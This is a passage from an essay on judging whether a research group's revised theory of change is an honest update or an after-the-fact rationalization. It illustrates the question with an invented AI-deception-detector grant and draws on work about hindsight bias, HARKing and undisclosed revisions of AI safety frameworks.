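# How to Tell an Honest Revision of a Research Project's Theory of Change from an After-the-Fact Rationalization

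## What it means to revise a project's route to impact, or to rationalize it

Researchers who want money or time for a project usually have to explain how it will do some good. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, this explanation is called a theory of change or a theory of impact. Sometimes the results undermine the theory and the researchers replace it. They may simply be learning from the results, or they may be protecting work they wanted to do anyway. A funder, a reviewer, a colleague or the researchers themselves may have to judge which.

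In an invented case, a funder gives a small group a two-year grant to build a deception detector, a program that reads a language model's internal activity and flags when the model is misleading its user. The group writes in its application that AI companies will run the detector on each new model and hold back any model it flags. After eighteen months, the detector catches lies from models that the group itself trained to lie, but does no better than chance on any other model. In its renewal application, the group writes, "The project's main contribution is the training of young researchers, six of whom now have hands-on experience with the internals of language models."

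Two different leaders could have written that sentence. One looked at the failed tests, gave up on the detector, and asked what the eighteen months had produced. She noticed that two of the six trainees had gone to safety teams that had struggled to hire, came to think training was the best reason to continue, and wrote it down. The other decided to continue on the evening the results came in, then looked for a reason, and training was the first respectable one he found. If all six trainees had left for banks, he would have written about the group's software instead. The sentence is true in both cases, so a funder who has only the sentence cannot tell which leader wrote it.

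### What a route to impact has to contain

The term "theory of change" comes from the evaluation of social programmes. Carol Weiss, who popularized it in the 1990s, thought complex programmes were hard to evaluate because the people behind them had never spelled out their assumptions. According to the Center for Theory of Change's *TOC Origins*, these people were vague about the "mini-steps" between the activity and the distant goal. A theory of change describes the steps by which a piece of work should lead to a stated good outcome. A route to impact is one chain of steps within it, and a project may claim several.

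A research project can have impact directly, through the use of its results, or indirectly, through side effects such as training people, persuading outsiders or building a field. *Impact stories for model internals*, a list of reasons for studying the insides of neural networks that grew out of a 2023 workshop, has examples of both. Auditing is a direct route, in which someone inspects a model for a dangerous trait that its behaviour in training did not show, then discards or repairs the model. Communicating risk is an indirect route, in which the research vividly shows how little anyone understands these systems. The list adds that progress in the research could instead create a false sense of security.

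Readers can judge a route to impact only if it names who will use the result, how they will use it, and what effect that use will have. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Theory of Change*, a guide for development programmes, gives the example of job training. "Training leads to higher income" leaves out that people must learn something and then apply it, and each link in that longer chain is an assumption that may turn out false. The sentence in the renewal application also leaves out the intermediate steps.

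| Route | Who acts | What they use | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, as first claimed (direct) | Companies' release teams | The detector, on each new model | Deceptive models stay unreleased |
| Training, as the renewal application has it (indirect) | Nobody named | No use named | Six people have experience |
| Training, filled in (indirect) | Safety teams with vacant posts | The trainees, as staff | Safety work gets done that would otherwise have waited |

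Unlike the version in the application, the filled-in version makes a claim that a critic can dispute. Perhaps the teams would have found other candidates just as good.

*Theory of Change Technical Papers* (Taplin, Clark and colleagues, 2013) recommends planning backwards by fixing the long-term goal, working out what must happen before it, and choosing activities last. It contrasts this with "so that" reasoning, which starts from an activity and adds a chain of consequences (more media coverage, so that the public cares, so that politicians care, so that the law changes). A replacement route for an existing project nearly always has the "so that" form, because the activity is already there. Taplin and colleagues do allow people to write a theory of change afterwards to learn from what happened. But finding a "so that" chain is weak evidence that the activity was worth choosing, because almost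 any activity will support one.

A revision replaces or reweights a claimed route to impact because evidence or circumstances changed. For example, training that the first application listed as a minor benefit may become the main justification. Rationalization means finding a reason for work one was going to do anyway, and presenting or believing it as the reason for doing it. Timing alone does not distinguish the two, since an honest project leader may also find her reason after the results. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) defines rationalization by a distorting factor, in which something other than good evidence, such as self-interest, makes a person favour a conclusion and then biases their search for arguments. Schwitzgebel and Ellis regard post-hoc reasoning as often perfectly permissible. For example, someone who reads an ice-cream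 lobby's study on the health benefits of ice cream is right to assume it is flawed before looking for the flaw.

### Three questions to keep apart

Whenever a route changes, it is easy to answer one of these questions and believe one has answered another:

- Is the account of the change truthful? That is, did the authors change the route for the reason they give?
- Is the new route sound? Would the named actor use the result, and would the effect follow?
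- Should the work go on, given what else the same money and people could do?

If the leader who decided first and looked for reasons later wrote the application, his account of the change is false. The route may still be sound, because safety teams have hired two trainees and want the other four. But if the group costs $900,000 a year, mostly for detector experiments that even the leader expects to fail, and a taught programme could train six such people for $300,000, the work should stop in its present form. If no such programme exists, the work may be worth continuing, though his account would still be false and the route would still be sound. The honest leader, meanwhile, could give a truthful account of a route that doesn't work, because she has misjudged how many safety teams are hiring.

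The truth of the account decides neither of the other questions, but it still matters. Schwitzgebel and Ellis argue that when people offer their real grounds, a critic who refutes those grounds can change their minds. A rationalizer's real basis stays hidden, so refuting the stated one only leads them to look for another. If a funder shows such a team that its training route is weak, the team will propose the software route next year. The truth of the account also matters because the funder depends on the same people for many facts that nobody outside the group can check.

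### Why asking people for their motives doesn't settle it

Asking the leader why he changed the route may not reveal whether his account is true, because he may well say that he cares about training, and mean it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis exclude deliberate lies from what they call rationalization. Similarly, in the clinical literature, *The Hierarchy of Defense Mechanisms* describes the person who rationalizes as usually unaware, or barely aware, of the underlying motive.

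In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman describes how this happens. When people act rationally, they choose an act based on their beliefs and desires. When they rationalize, they start from the act, invent beliefs and desires that would have made it sensible, and often then adopt them. In one experiment he describes, researchers tricked participants into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Thailand and Greece, and those who believed they had picked Greece came to like it more. Bettors also think a horse is likelier to win once they have bet on it. Later choices change too. In experiments where people choose between two things they value about equally, they pick the chosen one more often afterward. The invented reason has become a real preference, which people report correctly when asked.

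Cushman thinks people have a habit of rationalizing because it is useful on average. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit and social norms, which carry information even though they aren't reasoning. Someone who recoils from a snake without knowing why benefits from concluding that snakes are dangerous. He calls this conclusion a useful fiction, because it is true about snakes even though it isn't why she recoiled. An experienced researcher who sticks with a line of work by intuition might likewise be responding to something she can't yet state, and the reason she makes up may capture part of it.

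Cushman is explicit that this argument has a condition. If acts came only from sound reasoning or plain error, rationalizing would just spread the error from the act into the beliefs. The value of rationalizing therefore depends on what drove the act. A trained sense for good problems is a reasonable source, but the wish to keep a team employed contains no information about whether safety teams will hire the trainees. A research group with salaries at stake also differs from choices about holiday destinations and horses, probably for the worse, because the motive is stronger and there is more time to build the case.

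The philosopher Jesse Summers also defends rationalization, up to a point. In *Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc*, Summers (2016) describes people who rationalize as sincerely giving an explanation of their conduct that is much worse than another available one. He sees two benefits. People who give a reason for an act endorse it as a good reason in general, and so come under pressure to act on it consistently. The reason also gives the act a meaning, and giving it can make it true over time. For example, a man stops eating meat because his best friend did, says it is for ethical reasons, comes to feel the force of those reasons, and ends up acting on them.

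The leader in the invented case could change in the same way. Having written that training is the point, he may start to pick problems that teach well and to supervise the trainees properly, and in two years he may run the group for their sake. Schwitzgebel and Ellis call a similar process "basis shifting": a person starts out biased, investigates, and happens to find fully satisfactory grounds, which then become the real ones. So "We continued because of the training" can be false of the decision in March and true of the decision two years later. Summers leaves open whether the costs of rationalization outweigh its benefits. Schwitzgebel and Ellis conclude that they do, at least when the aim is to find the truth, because rationalizers end up more confident than the evidence allows.

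Introspection is not much of a remedy for rationalization. Schwitzgebel and Ellis review evidence that people see bias in others more readily than in themselves, and they suggest that a person who searches for bias and finds none may end up more confident than before. Intelligence and philosophical training don't seem to protect people either, though Schwitzgebel and Ellis call the evidence limited. They also warn that being quick to see rationalization in other people can itself be a rationalization, an excuse to ignore what those people say.

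Rationalization is easier in alignment research than in most fields. *What just happened?*, a critique by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that this is because the future could go so many ways that nearly any line of work helps in some scenario, and a person with a motive will dwell on that scenario. The researcher recalls a colleague defending WebGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT models that could browse the web, as alignment work, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. This is one participant's memory, coloured by hindsight, and the colleague's argument may have been sincere, which makes it hard to tell whether it was a rationalization.

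Comparison sometimes exposes a distorting factor. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe an experiment by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner in which participants assessed college applicants and then ranked the admission criteria by importance. When a Black applicant had excellent school grades and poor test scores, participants who scored high on a measure of prejudice tended to rank test scores higher. When the applicant had good scores and mediocre grades, they tended to rank grades higher. Each ranking is defensible on its own, and any one participant would have defended theirs if questioned. The pattern appears only when the two conditions are compared. For a research project, the nearest equivalent is to compare what the researchers wrote before the results with what they wrote after.

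### A biased person may still be right

Even if the comparison shows that the leader rationalized, the training route may still be good. Rejecting it for that reason alone would be the genetic fallacy, which judges a belief by where it came from. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study indicated she would lose otherwise. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. Klement argues that learning that a belief came from a haphazard process may show that the believer isn't justified in holding it, but doesn't show that the belief is false, since even a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random is right half the time.

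However, a 50% chance is generous for a route to impact. A route with three independent steps, each with a 50% chance of holding, works one time in eight. If the leader picked the training route for convenience, his choice gives no reason to expect better or worse odds than that.

Some philosophers give more weight to a belief's origins. In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), Maarten Boudry argues that the history of a belief is irrelevant only to someone with solid independent grounds for it. Nazi Germany's early campaign against smoking is no argument for cigarettes, because the medical evidence doesn't depend on who ran the campaign. But if a friend says the CIA is tapping his phone, and it turns out that he has persecutory delusions, most people will sensibly stop worrying about the CIA. *The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay on a forum where alignment researchers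 discuss their work, makes the related point that origins can also be a reason for trust. People trust a chess computer's move because they know how the program searches, although they can't evaluate the position themselves.

These views are more compatible than they seem. How much the origin of a new route should count depends on how much the reviewer can check without relying on its authors. Hiring records will show whether safety teams employ the trainees, and once the reviewer has those records, the leader's motives hardly matter. The reviewer can look up little to test a claim like "This work will help to build the field", and so has to rely on the authors' judgement. Evidence that something distorted that judgement is a reason to rely on it less.

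### Why constancy is no proof of honesty

A change of route is not suspicious in itself. Taplin and colleagues expect people to refine a theory of change as monitoring data come in. They also let a group lower its "accountability ceiling" if too much turns out to be beyond its control. This ceiling separates the outcomes the group is accountable for from those it only hopes to contribute to.

The circumstances a project was planned for can also change. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted AI safety papers by subject and found that the share on interpretability and understanding fell from 55.9% in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. The paper links the shift to the arrival of large language models and chat products. These counts can't show why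 any particular group changed direction, but a group that planned its work in 2020 and still gives the same account of who will use it should have to explain why that account hasn't changed.

Sometimes researchers have a duty to revise their route to impact. Once the detector has failed on every model the group didn't build, a renewal application that still promises companies a working detector misleads the funder, even if it matches the original plan. Keeping the original route can also be a rationalization. In the experiments Cushman describes, people raise their opinion of whatever they have already chosen, which predicts that researchers will cling to a first route at least as readily as they will grab a new one. A leader who explains away each failed test to keep the detector route alive is protecting the work just as much as the one who switches to training.

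So a judgement has to rest on more than whether the route changed and what its authors now say about their reasons. It proceeds in this order:

1. Establish from dated records (grant applications, plans, talks, posts) what the authors claimed and when, and whether they reported the change. An unreported switch resembles HARKing, "hypothesizing after the results are known", in which scientists present a hypothesis formed from the results as if it had come first.
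2. Find out whether they had considered the new route before the old one failed.
3. Ask whether the new route would have justified starting the work, bearing in mind Gregory Lewis's warning about "suspicious convergence", the happy discovery that a new argument favours what one was already doing.
4. Ask what outcome, by what date, would now lead the authors to say that the new route has failed.
5. Combine the answers, and only then decide what to do about the work, as an outsider can with the well-documented change of direction among interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind.

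## Establishing what was claimed, when, and whether the change was reported

To judge a change of route, a reviewer first has to know exactly what changed. That takes a few entries copied from documents: the old route, the event that undermined it, the new route, and the date and wording of the switch. For the group with the deception detector, the entries might look like this.

| | Document | Date | Content |
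|---|---|---|---|
| Old route | Grant application | May 2024 | AI companies will run the detector on each new model and hold back any model it flags. Minor benefit: trainees gain experience |
| Event | Shared lab log | 12 March 2026 | Chance performance on every model the group didn't train |
| New route | Renewal application | June 2026 | "The project's main contribution is the training of young researchers" |
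| Report of the change | None | | |

The date of the event matters most, because only someone writing after 12 March could have fitted a document to the results. But projects rarely fail on a single day. If a trainee saw poor results on one outside model in December, the reviewer should use December as the date instead, because from then on somebody in the group had a motive to look for another reason to continue.

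The reviewer should also copy the wording instead of summarizing it. "Companies will run the detector" is a stronger claim than "companies could run the detector", and someone writing a summary after the failure can easily change "will" to "could".

### Which records to rely on

Authors can change some records more easily than others. From hardest to easiest:

1. A copy that somebody else holds, such as the funder's file of the application, a plan in a public registry that stamps the date, or an email in the recipient's inbox.
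2. A public text that other people have archived or quoted.
3. A page the authors control, such as a website, a blog post or a shared planning document.
4. What the authors remember.

Organisations sometimes change their own web pages without notice. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve AI developers' safety frameworks, which set out how each company will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file with a different text but kept the same address or version label. Two of these replacements materially changed a commitment. Anthropic published a list of changes covering four versions of a related compliance document, but has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so nobody can check the list against them. Zhu took fourteen files from the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web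 pages, and could not retrieve three known versions.

Zhu also computed a hash of each file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the text. A funder can do the same on the day an application arrives, or just keep the PDF.

A record that is hard to alter isn't necessarily candid. People write grant applications to win money, so the 2024 application proves what the group told the funder but is weaker evidence of what the group believed. Suppose the leader's private notes from 2024 read, "Detector probably won't generalize, but it's a great way to train people." Then the training route isn't new, and the funder's complaint should be about the original application. Reviewers should get both kinds of record when possible.

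### Why memory will not do

People misremember their past expectations in a predictable direction, so asking the group what it used to think is unreliable, even though it would be much less work.

The classic demonstration is Fischhoff and Beyth's *I Knew It Would Happen*, a 1974 technical report that became a journal article in 1975. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, the two psychologists asked students at two Israeli universities to estimate the probability, from 0 to 100%, of each of fifteen possible outcomes of a visit, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space program. Either two weeks or several months later, they unexpectedly asked the students to write down the same probabilities again. Students who had forgotten a number were to give the one they would have given at the time. Each student then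 marked which outcomes had happened.

When students believed an outcome had happened, about three-quarters of them mostly remembered giving it a higher probability than they really had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after several months. The effect was weaker for outcomes they believed had not happened, where 57% mostly remembered giving a lower probability, which is not clearly different from chance. On a line Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers, an outcome that students had rated at 30% and later believed had happened was remembered as about 65%, although some points on the line rest on five or fewer judgements.

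The students forgot that they had been surprised. As far as they knew, 10% of the outcomes they had originally rated impossible happened, but hardly any of the outcomes they remembered rating below 30% did.

A leader whose detector has just failed will probably remember having always thought it a long shot. If he does, the switch to training will look smaller to him than it was, and hardly worth reporting. The funder's memory is no more reliable. Once she knows the detector failed, she may feel that any competent group would have seen it coming. These predictions extrapolate from students who were recalling forecasts about politics and had nothing at stake. The leader is recalling his own reasons and has salaries to pay, and those stakes seem more likely to worsen the bias than to remove it.

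Later evidence on hindsight bias is mixed. The replication atlas kept by FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists three attempts to repeat a related experiment that Fischhoff published in 1975, in which people who already knew an outcome judged how likely it had been. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* reports that one attempt succeeded and two failed. The success was Chen and colleagues' *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), which had 890 participants and found a moderately large effect of 0.6 standard deviations. The failures date from 2024 and 2025. None of the three repeated the Nixon memory task. On memory, a review by Blank and colleagues cites a 1977 study in which Fischhoff found similar distortions when people recalled their earlier answers to factual questions.

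Even if the bias turned out to be small, a reviewer would still need documents, because nobody outside the group can check a memory.

### A public series of plans

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has documented his research plan unusually well. He set it out in a forum post in late 2021 and has published an update around the end of every year since.

In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2021) described first clearing up the basic confusions about agency, roughly what it means for a system to have goals and a picture of the world, and then building an AI that correctly learns human values and acts on them. He gave this a better than even chance of working in time. The plan relied on an assumption he called "load-bearing", that within about five years the field would go from not knowing which questions to ask to having a general roadmap and a set of tools. As a milestone, he hoped to have efficient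 algorithms ready to demonstrate by the first half of 2022 for extracting "natural abstractions", concepts that many different kinds of mind would arrive at on their own.

A reader can set these claims beside what came later.

| | Late 2021 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Algorithms ready in the first half of 2022 | Missed, as he reported in December 2022 |
| What the AI should pursue | Human values | From 2022, an open question; from 2023, a good target found among the AI's own concepts |
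| Load-bearing assumption | Shared roadmap and tools within about five years | Largely given up by the end of 2024 |
| Chance of success | Better than 50% | Below 50% by the end of 2024 |

Wentworth's lowered odds are a good example of a reported revision. He gave the new estimate and explained that the assumption he had flagged three years earlier had failed. Because he flagged it so early, readers have no reason to suspect that he picked it to suit the outcome.

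He reported the missed milestone just as plainly. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) he recalled hoping to have the algorithms by a date six months before the update, which matches the date in the 2021 post. When asked for details, he said that attempts in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells, "basically did not work", while a limited version in an image-generating network "worked quite well". In early 2024 he and a colleague finished a three-to-four-month project to build an image editor on the same theory. He reported that it had not worked very well and called the project a major mistake. When a reader asked how this squared with the earlier success, he answered that the results had been about equally good both times but he had raised his standard. The earlier test had used a tiny network, and the new aim was much more ambitious. A reader who saw only the dated posts would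 have concluded that the results had got worse.

The change in what the AI should pursue is easier to miss. Wentworth (2025) writes in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that the plan "hasn't changed too much over the past few years" and refers readers to *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) for the full account. That's fair as a comparison with 2023, but the second step has changed since 2021. He announced this change in 2022, and one commenter was glad of it while another was sad. But a newcomer who starts with the 2025 update has to go back four years to see the change, and the update gives no odds of success.

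It remains unclear whether the posts still read as they did when published, because authors can edit posts on that forum. For example, a May 2023 post that links to Wentworth's now has a title beginning "[outdated] My current theory of change", and its author presumably added the first word later. Nothing suggests that Wentworth has altered his posts, and commenters quoted his sentence about the milestone in 2022, so their comments preserve its wording from that time.

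Natural abstraction was the centre of John Wentworth's research in 2021 and still was in 2025, although the target of his plan and its odds had changed. *The Plan − 2023 Version* explains that he picks "robust bottlenecks", problems that stand in the way of many different plans, so that the work still makes sense after surprises. That may be good planning, but it's also the explanation that someone very attached to a topic would find most convincing, and a reader can't tell from dated posts which it is.

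### Presenting a new route as if it were the old one

Making such a change without reporting it is the counterpart of HARKing, Kerr's (1998) term for presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had been formed before. A researcher who reports the change might write, "We did not predict this pattern. Having seen it, we suggest the following explanation." The explanation may be identical in both cases, but readers of the open version know that the data that suggested it haven't tested it.

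The detector group's renewal application is the undeclared kind. A newcomer at the funder who reads it will assume that training was the plan all along. An open version would be:

"In our 2024 application, we promised a detector that companies would use on new models. The detector failed on every model we didn't train ourselves, and we no longer expect companies to use it. We now justify the project by the training it provides, which we listed in the application as a minor benefit."

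*The Costs of HARKing* (Rubin, 2022) distinguishes three forms of HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). After seeing the results, a researcher may construct a new hypothesis, retrieve one from the published literature, or suppress one they did hold. Rubin considers constructing never acceptable, retrieving always acceptable, and suppressing acceptable only if the hypothesis was poorly tested and has no bearing on the conclusions. A group whose route to impact fails may similarly make up a new one, take one from an existing list, or leave out the route that failed. Leaving it out does the funder the most damage, because she may be paying two other groups to build detectors without having been told that this group's detector worked only on models it had trained to lie.

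### A short form for reporting a changed route

Psychologists have already had to work out how to report departures from a plan. Many now preregister their studies, filing their hypotheses and methods with a dated registry before they look at the data. They may later depart from the plan because something goes wrong or they learn something. When researchers checked 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science*, they found departures in 25. More than a third of those 25 disclosed none of their departures, and nearly nine in ten failed to disclose at least one.

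One remedy is a standard table with a row for each departure from the plan. The authors quote the original wording, describe what they did instead, and explain how the difference should affect a reader's view of the findings. They also use fixed lists to record the type of departure (such as a changed hypothesis or sample size), the reason for it (an error in the plan, data that made the plan impossible, new knowledge, a reviewer's request), and when it happened, from before data collection to after they knew the results. A separate part of the table covers decisions the plan had left open.

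For a changed route, the table can shrink to one short page.

| Entry | What the group writes | The detector group |
|---|---|---|
| Old route | Original wording, with document and date | "AI companies will run the detector on each new model" (application, May 2024) |
| Event | What happened, and when anyone in the group first knew | Chance performance on all outside models, 12 March 2026 |
| New route | Who will use what, and to what effect | Safety teams with vacant posts will hire the trainees, and do work that would have waited |
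| Timing | When the group first wrote this down as the main reason | April 2026, after the results |
| Reason | Why this route justifies continuing | Two trainees have already joined safety teams |
| Left open | What the old plan didn't specify | Which companies would use the detector |
| For the reader | What to stop expecting | A detector that works on other people's models |

Groups may worry that they will lose the grant if they fill this in. The nearest evidence is a survey of 34 psychology journal editors, who imagined two manuscripts that departed from a registered plan. When the authors had reported and explained the departure, the editors' opinion of the manuscript stayed about the same or rose slightly. When a reviewer had discovered it, their opinion fell sharply. Only a fifth of the invited editors took part, and people often treat imaginary authors more fairly than real ones.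 Still, the result suggests that reporting a change does less harm to a group's reputation than having someone else discover it.

### Measuring what an account leaves out

A group may fill in the form and still leave out most of what changed. Zhu's study of AI safety frameworks offers a way to measure this by comparing the changes developers made with those they reported to readers.

Zhu split each framework into commitments, such as a promise to run a certain evaluation or consult outside experts. This gave 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions, and Zhu traced each one from the earlier version to the later. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, the commitment's scope, its strength, or the threshold that triggers it. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment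 had changed in that direction. Developers had published some account for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes.

| What the developer's account tells a reader | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The commitment, or its class, and the direction it moved | 140 | 36% |
| The commitment or its class, without the direction or substance | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about it | 118 | 30% |

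Zhu reports two rates of silent revision, 64% if a vague mention counts as silence and 30% if it doesn't. Under the first definition, developers were silent about 70% of the commitments they weakened, removed or moved elsewhere, and 52% of those they strengthened. Google DeepMind, for instance, removed the example of a doubling from its threshold for AI speeding up AI research, and described the capability levels as "sharpened" in its announcement.

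The same method works on two grant applications. Suppose the detector group's 2024 application made four claims: the detector will work on models the group didn't train, companies will run it, companies will hold back the models it flags, and trainees will gain experience. By 2026 the group has dropped the three claims about the detector and promoted the one about trainees. If a funder has only the sentence in the renewal application, she learns of none of these changes, so the silent rate is 100%. If the group adds "In view of the detector's results, we have shifted our emphasis to training", she learns that training has moved up and that something has happened to the detector, but not that the group has given up on companies using it. The rate is then 75% on the strict reading and zero on the lenient one. The open version quoted earlier lowers the strict rate to 25%, or to zero if "we no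 longer expect companies to use it" also covers holding back flagged models.

With so few claims, the percentage depends heavily on how the reviewer divides the text. If she treats the three detector claims as one, the rate falls from 75% to 50%. Zhu found the same effect on a larger scale, with the strict rate falling from 64% to 49% when whole sections were the unit. For a single project, the list of unreported changes is more useful than the rate.

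Zhu was also the only human who coded the changes. Language models did the first pass and all the reliability checks, and they agreed least about whether a change was vaguely mentioned or properly announced. On the three-way choice that includes this distinction, agreement between Zhu's codes and those of two further models fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. But the gap between weakened and strengthened commitments remained when the coder changed. Nobody has run the same count on other kinds of regulated document, so it's unclear whether 64% is high. Zhu explicitly makes no claim about motive.

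When Anthropic released version 3.1 of its framework, it published a written summary and a marked-up comparison with version 3.0. The comparison showed all five material changes, but the written accounts omitted two. Even a well-argued explanation of why a plan changed can omit material changes. A funder should therefore ask for the old and new applications with the differences marked before asking for the reasons.

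### Does it matter whether the group reported the change?

Rubin thinks the harm of undisclosed HARKing is overrated. Suppose a researcher finds that students who eat an apple a day are in a better mood. She then looks up published theory and evidence that apples contain vitamin C and that vitamin C improves mood, and writes the paper as if she had predicted the result. Rubin points out that readers can still judge the prediction by that theory and evidence, which don't depend on her result, and then ask how far the result supports it. Neither step depends on when she thought of the idea. His argument applies to routes too, because whether safety teams would hire the trainees doesn't depend on when the leader thought of training.

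Kerr had anticipated this and objected that, because of hindsight bias, people who know a result may be unable to reconstruct how plausible a hypothesis seemed without it. Rubin answers that the bias can distort a researcher's private sense of plausibility but not the public case for the hypothesis, which has to rest on reasons others can check.

That answer works where such reasons exist, but when a route offers little to look up, as with field-building, the funder must rely on the private sense of plausibility that Kerr distrusted.

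Rubin's own illustration also relies on the audience knowing the original target. In a shorter essay on the same argument, he imagines a markswoman, Jane, who misses her target, secretly paints a new one around the bullet hole, and tells her friends that she is a good shot who can't adjust for wind. She pretends that she had expected to hit the new target. Her friends know that she has only trained indoors and that there was a strong crosswind, so they can sensibly conclude that she may be right. But Jane also tells them which target she aimed at, whereas the detector group's renewal application doesn't mention the original target, so the funder has less to go on than Jane's friends.

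The funder also can't see how many routes the group tried. Suppose the group considered ten, all of them worthless, and each had a 10% chance of looking convincing on paper. The chance that at least one looked convincing is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A funder who sees only that one will think it had a 10% chance of looking convincing by luck. She needs to know about the other nine unless she can check the route independently, in which case they matter much less and Rubin is mostly right.

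An unreported change can still be honest, however. The psychologists who left departures out of their papers explained that reviewers had suggested the changes, that they had made typing errors in the plan, or that the details had seemed too minor to mention. Some of these explanations may be rationalizations, but most sound like ordinary carelessness. A research group that has discussed only training since March may forget that its funder wasn't part of those discussions.

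Reporting the change doesn't prove that the revision was honest, either. Suppose 100 groups adopt a new theory of change after a failure, and half are honest revisers and half are rationalizers. If 80% of the honest groups and 50% of the rationalizers report the change, 65 groups report it, and 40 of those are honest. A report therefore raises the chance that a group is honest from 50% to 62%. Only 10 of the 35 silent groups are honest, so silence lowers the chance to 29%. These rates are invented, but silence is stronger evidence than a report whenever most groups of both kinds report.

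Sincere rationalizers quite likely report changes as often as honest groups do, and if they do, a funder can't tell the two apart by whether they reported. The leader who decided on the evening of 12 March to continue the project, and found his reason afterwards, isn't aware of having anything to hide. He can fill in every line of the form accurately, including the embarrassing one about timing. Under "Reason" he will write that two trainees have joined safety teams, which is true, and he will believe that this is why the project should go on. He won't mention that he would have accepted another reason just as readily, because he doesn't know it.

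## Was the new route considered beforehand?

A leader who sincerely rationalizes can complete the form without writing anything false, so a reviewer needs evidence that doesn't depend on how well the leader knows himself. The best evidence is what he wrote about the new route while he still expected the old one to work. If he argued for training in May 2024, when he thought the detector would succeed, he can't have made up the argument to cope with the results of March 2026.

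The group's 2024 application did mention training as a minor benefit. How much credit the group deserves for this depends on why it helps to name a route early. Philosophers of science have argued about a very similar question since the nineteenth century: does a fact support a theory more strongly if the theorist predicted it than if she already knew it and built the theory to fit?

### What a successful prediction is evidence of

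*Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) compares two people predicting coin tosses. A man watches 99 tosses, reports the results, and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. A woman predicts all 100 results in advance, also ending with heads, and her first 99 are correct. Both now assert the same sequence, and the same 99 tosses agree with it. Yet the people Maher asked gave the man's final prediction a probability of about 1/2 and the woman's a probability near 1.

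They reasoned that she must have some reliable way of foreseeing tosses. A guesser gets 99 tosses right about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts, so even someone who had put the chance of such a method at one in a trillion should now be nearly certain that she has it. The man has given no evidence that he can predict anything. Maher uses the rules of probability and a few assumptions to show that a successful prediction is evidence about the method that produced the claim. One assumption is that the audience is unsure how good the method is. If everyone already knew that the woman was guessing, her 99 successes would be no evidence about the hundredth toss.

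A project leader makes few predictions, which limits what a funder can learn from them. In a made-up example, suppose 30% of leaders are good judges of which side benefits of their work will matter. The benefits these leaders predict occur 60% of the time, against 20% for other leaders. When a benefit that a leader named in advance occurs, the chance that the leader is a good judge rises from 30% to 56%. If the leader names it only afterwards, the chance stays at 30%, since anyone can name a benefit that has already occurred.

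The rise to 56% isn't justified for the detector group. People who spend eighteen months studying the internals of language models will gain experience whatever happens, so the prediction in the group's application could hardly fail. If the group had predicted that safety teams would hire some of the trainees by 2026, the two hires would have counted as a success.

Maher's historical example is Dmitri Mendeleev, who in 1871 used gaps in his periodic table to describe three undiscovered elements. Chemists were sceptical until others found two of them. The Royal Society gave Mendeleev a medal in 1882, four years before anyone found the third. Maher argues that two more elements, added to the 62 already known, were too few to explain why chemists changed their minds, so they must have been impressed that Mendeleev had predicted them. This is still disputed. Douglas and Magnus, who survey the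 debate in *State of the field*, find it unclear whether the new elements or the table's organization of already known facts persuaded chemists.

### When fitting the facts afterwards is harmless

John Maynard Keynes thought the special virtue of prediction was imaginary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he held that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason makes the hypothesis stronger. A guess gains no support from being made early. If the detector group listed training because the application form had a box for wider benefits, it was guessing in Keynes's sense. If it had written in 2024 which safety teams couldn't fill their posts, and why, it would have had a reason for the claim, and that reason would be just as good if the group had first written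 it down in 2026.

Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the first 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads, and both people say the hundredth will follow the pattern. Hardly anyone then trusts the woman more than the man, because the audience can see for itself why the sequence should continue. Similarly, if two safety teams have signed agreements to take the group's next four trainees, a funder doesn't need to ask when the leader thought of the idea.

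In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) identify the danger as overfitting, which means adapting a theory so closely to the observations that it captures their accidents as well as the pattern behind them. A wiggly curve drawn through every point on a graph will miss the next point badly, because it follows the errors in the old ones. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that building a theory to fit known data is a defective method only when the theorist does nothing to guard against overfitting. In one of their examples, Marsha lays a tape measure along her desk, reads 150 centimetres, and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. She formed her hypothesis after seeing the data, but she had little room to overfit because she had only one number to adjust.

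A leader can also overfit a route to impact. He has to say who will use the result, how, and to what effect, and after eighteen months he can choose each answer to match what the project produced. "Safety teams hire our trainees" gives him few details to adjust. "Small safety teams hire trainees who have studied models trained to lie and have published a paper on it" may describe only the two trainees who were hired. Even the simpler claim rests on little evidence, because two hires out of six give a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 78% for the long-run hiring rate.

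### Why the date is only a stand-in

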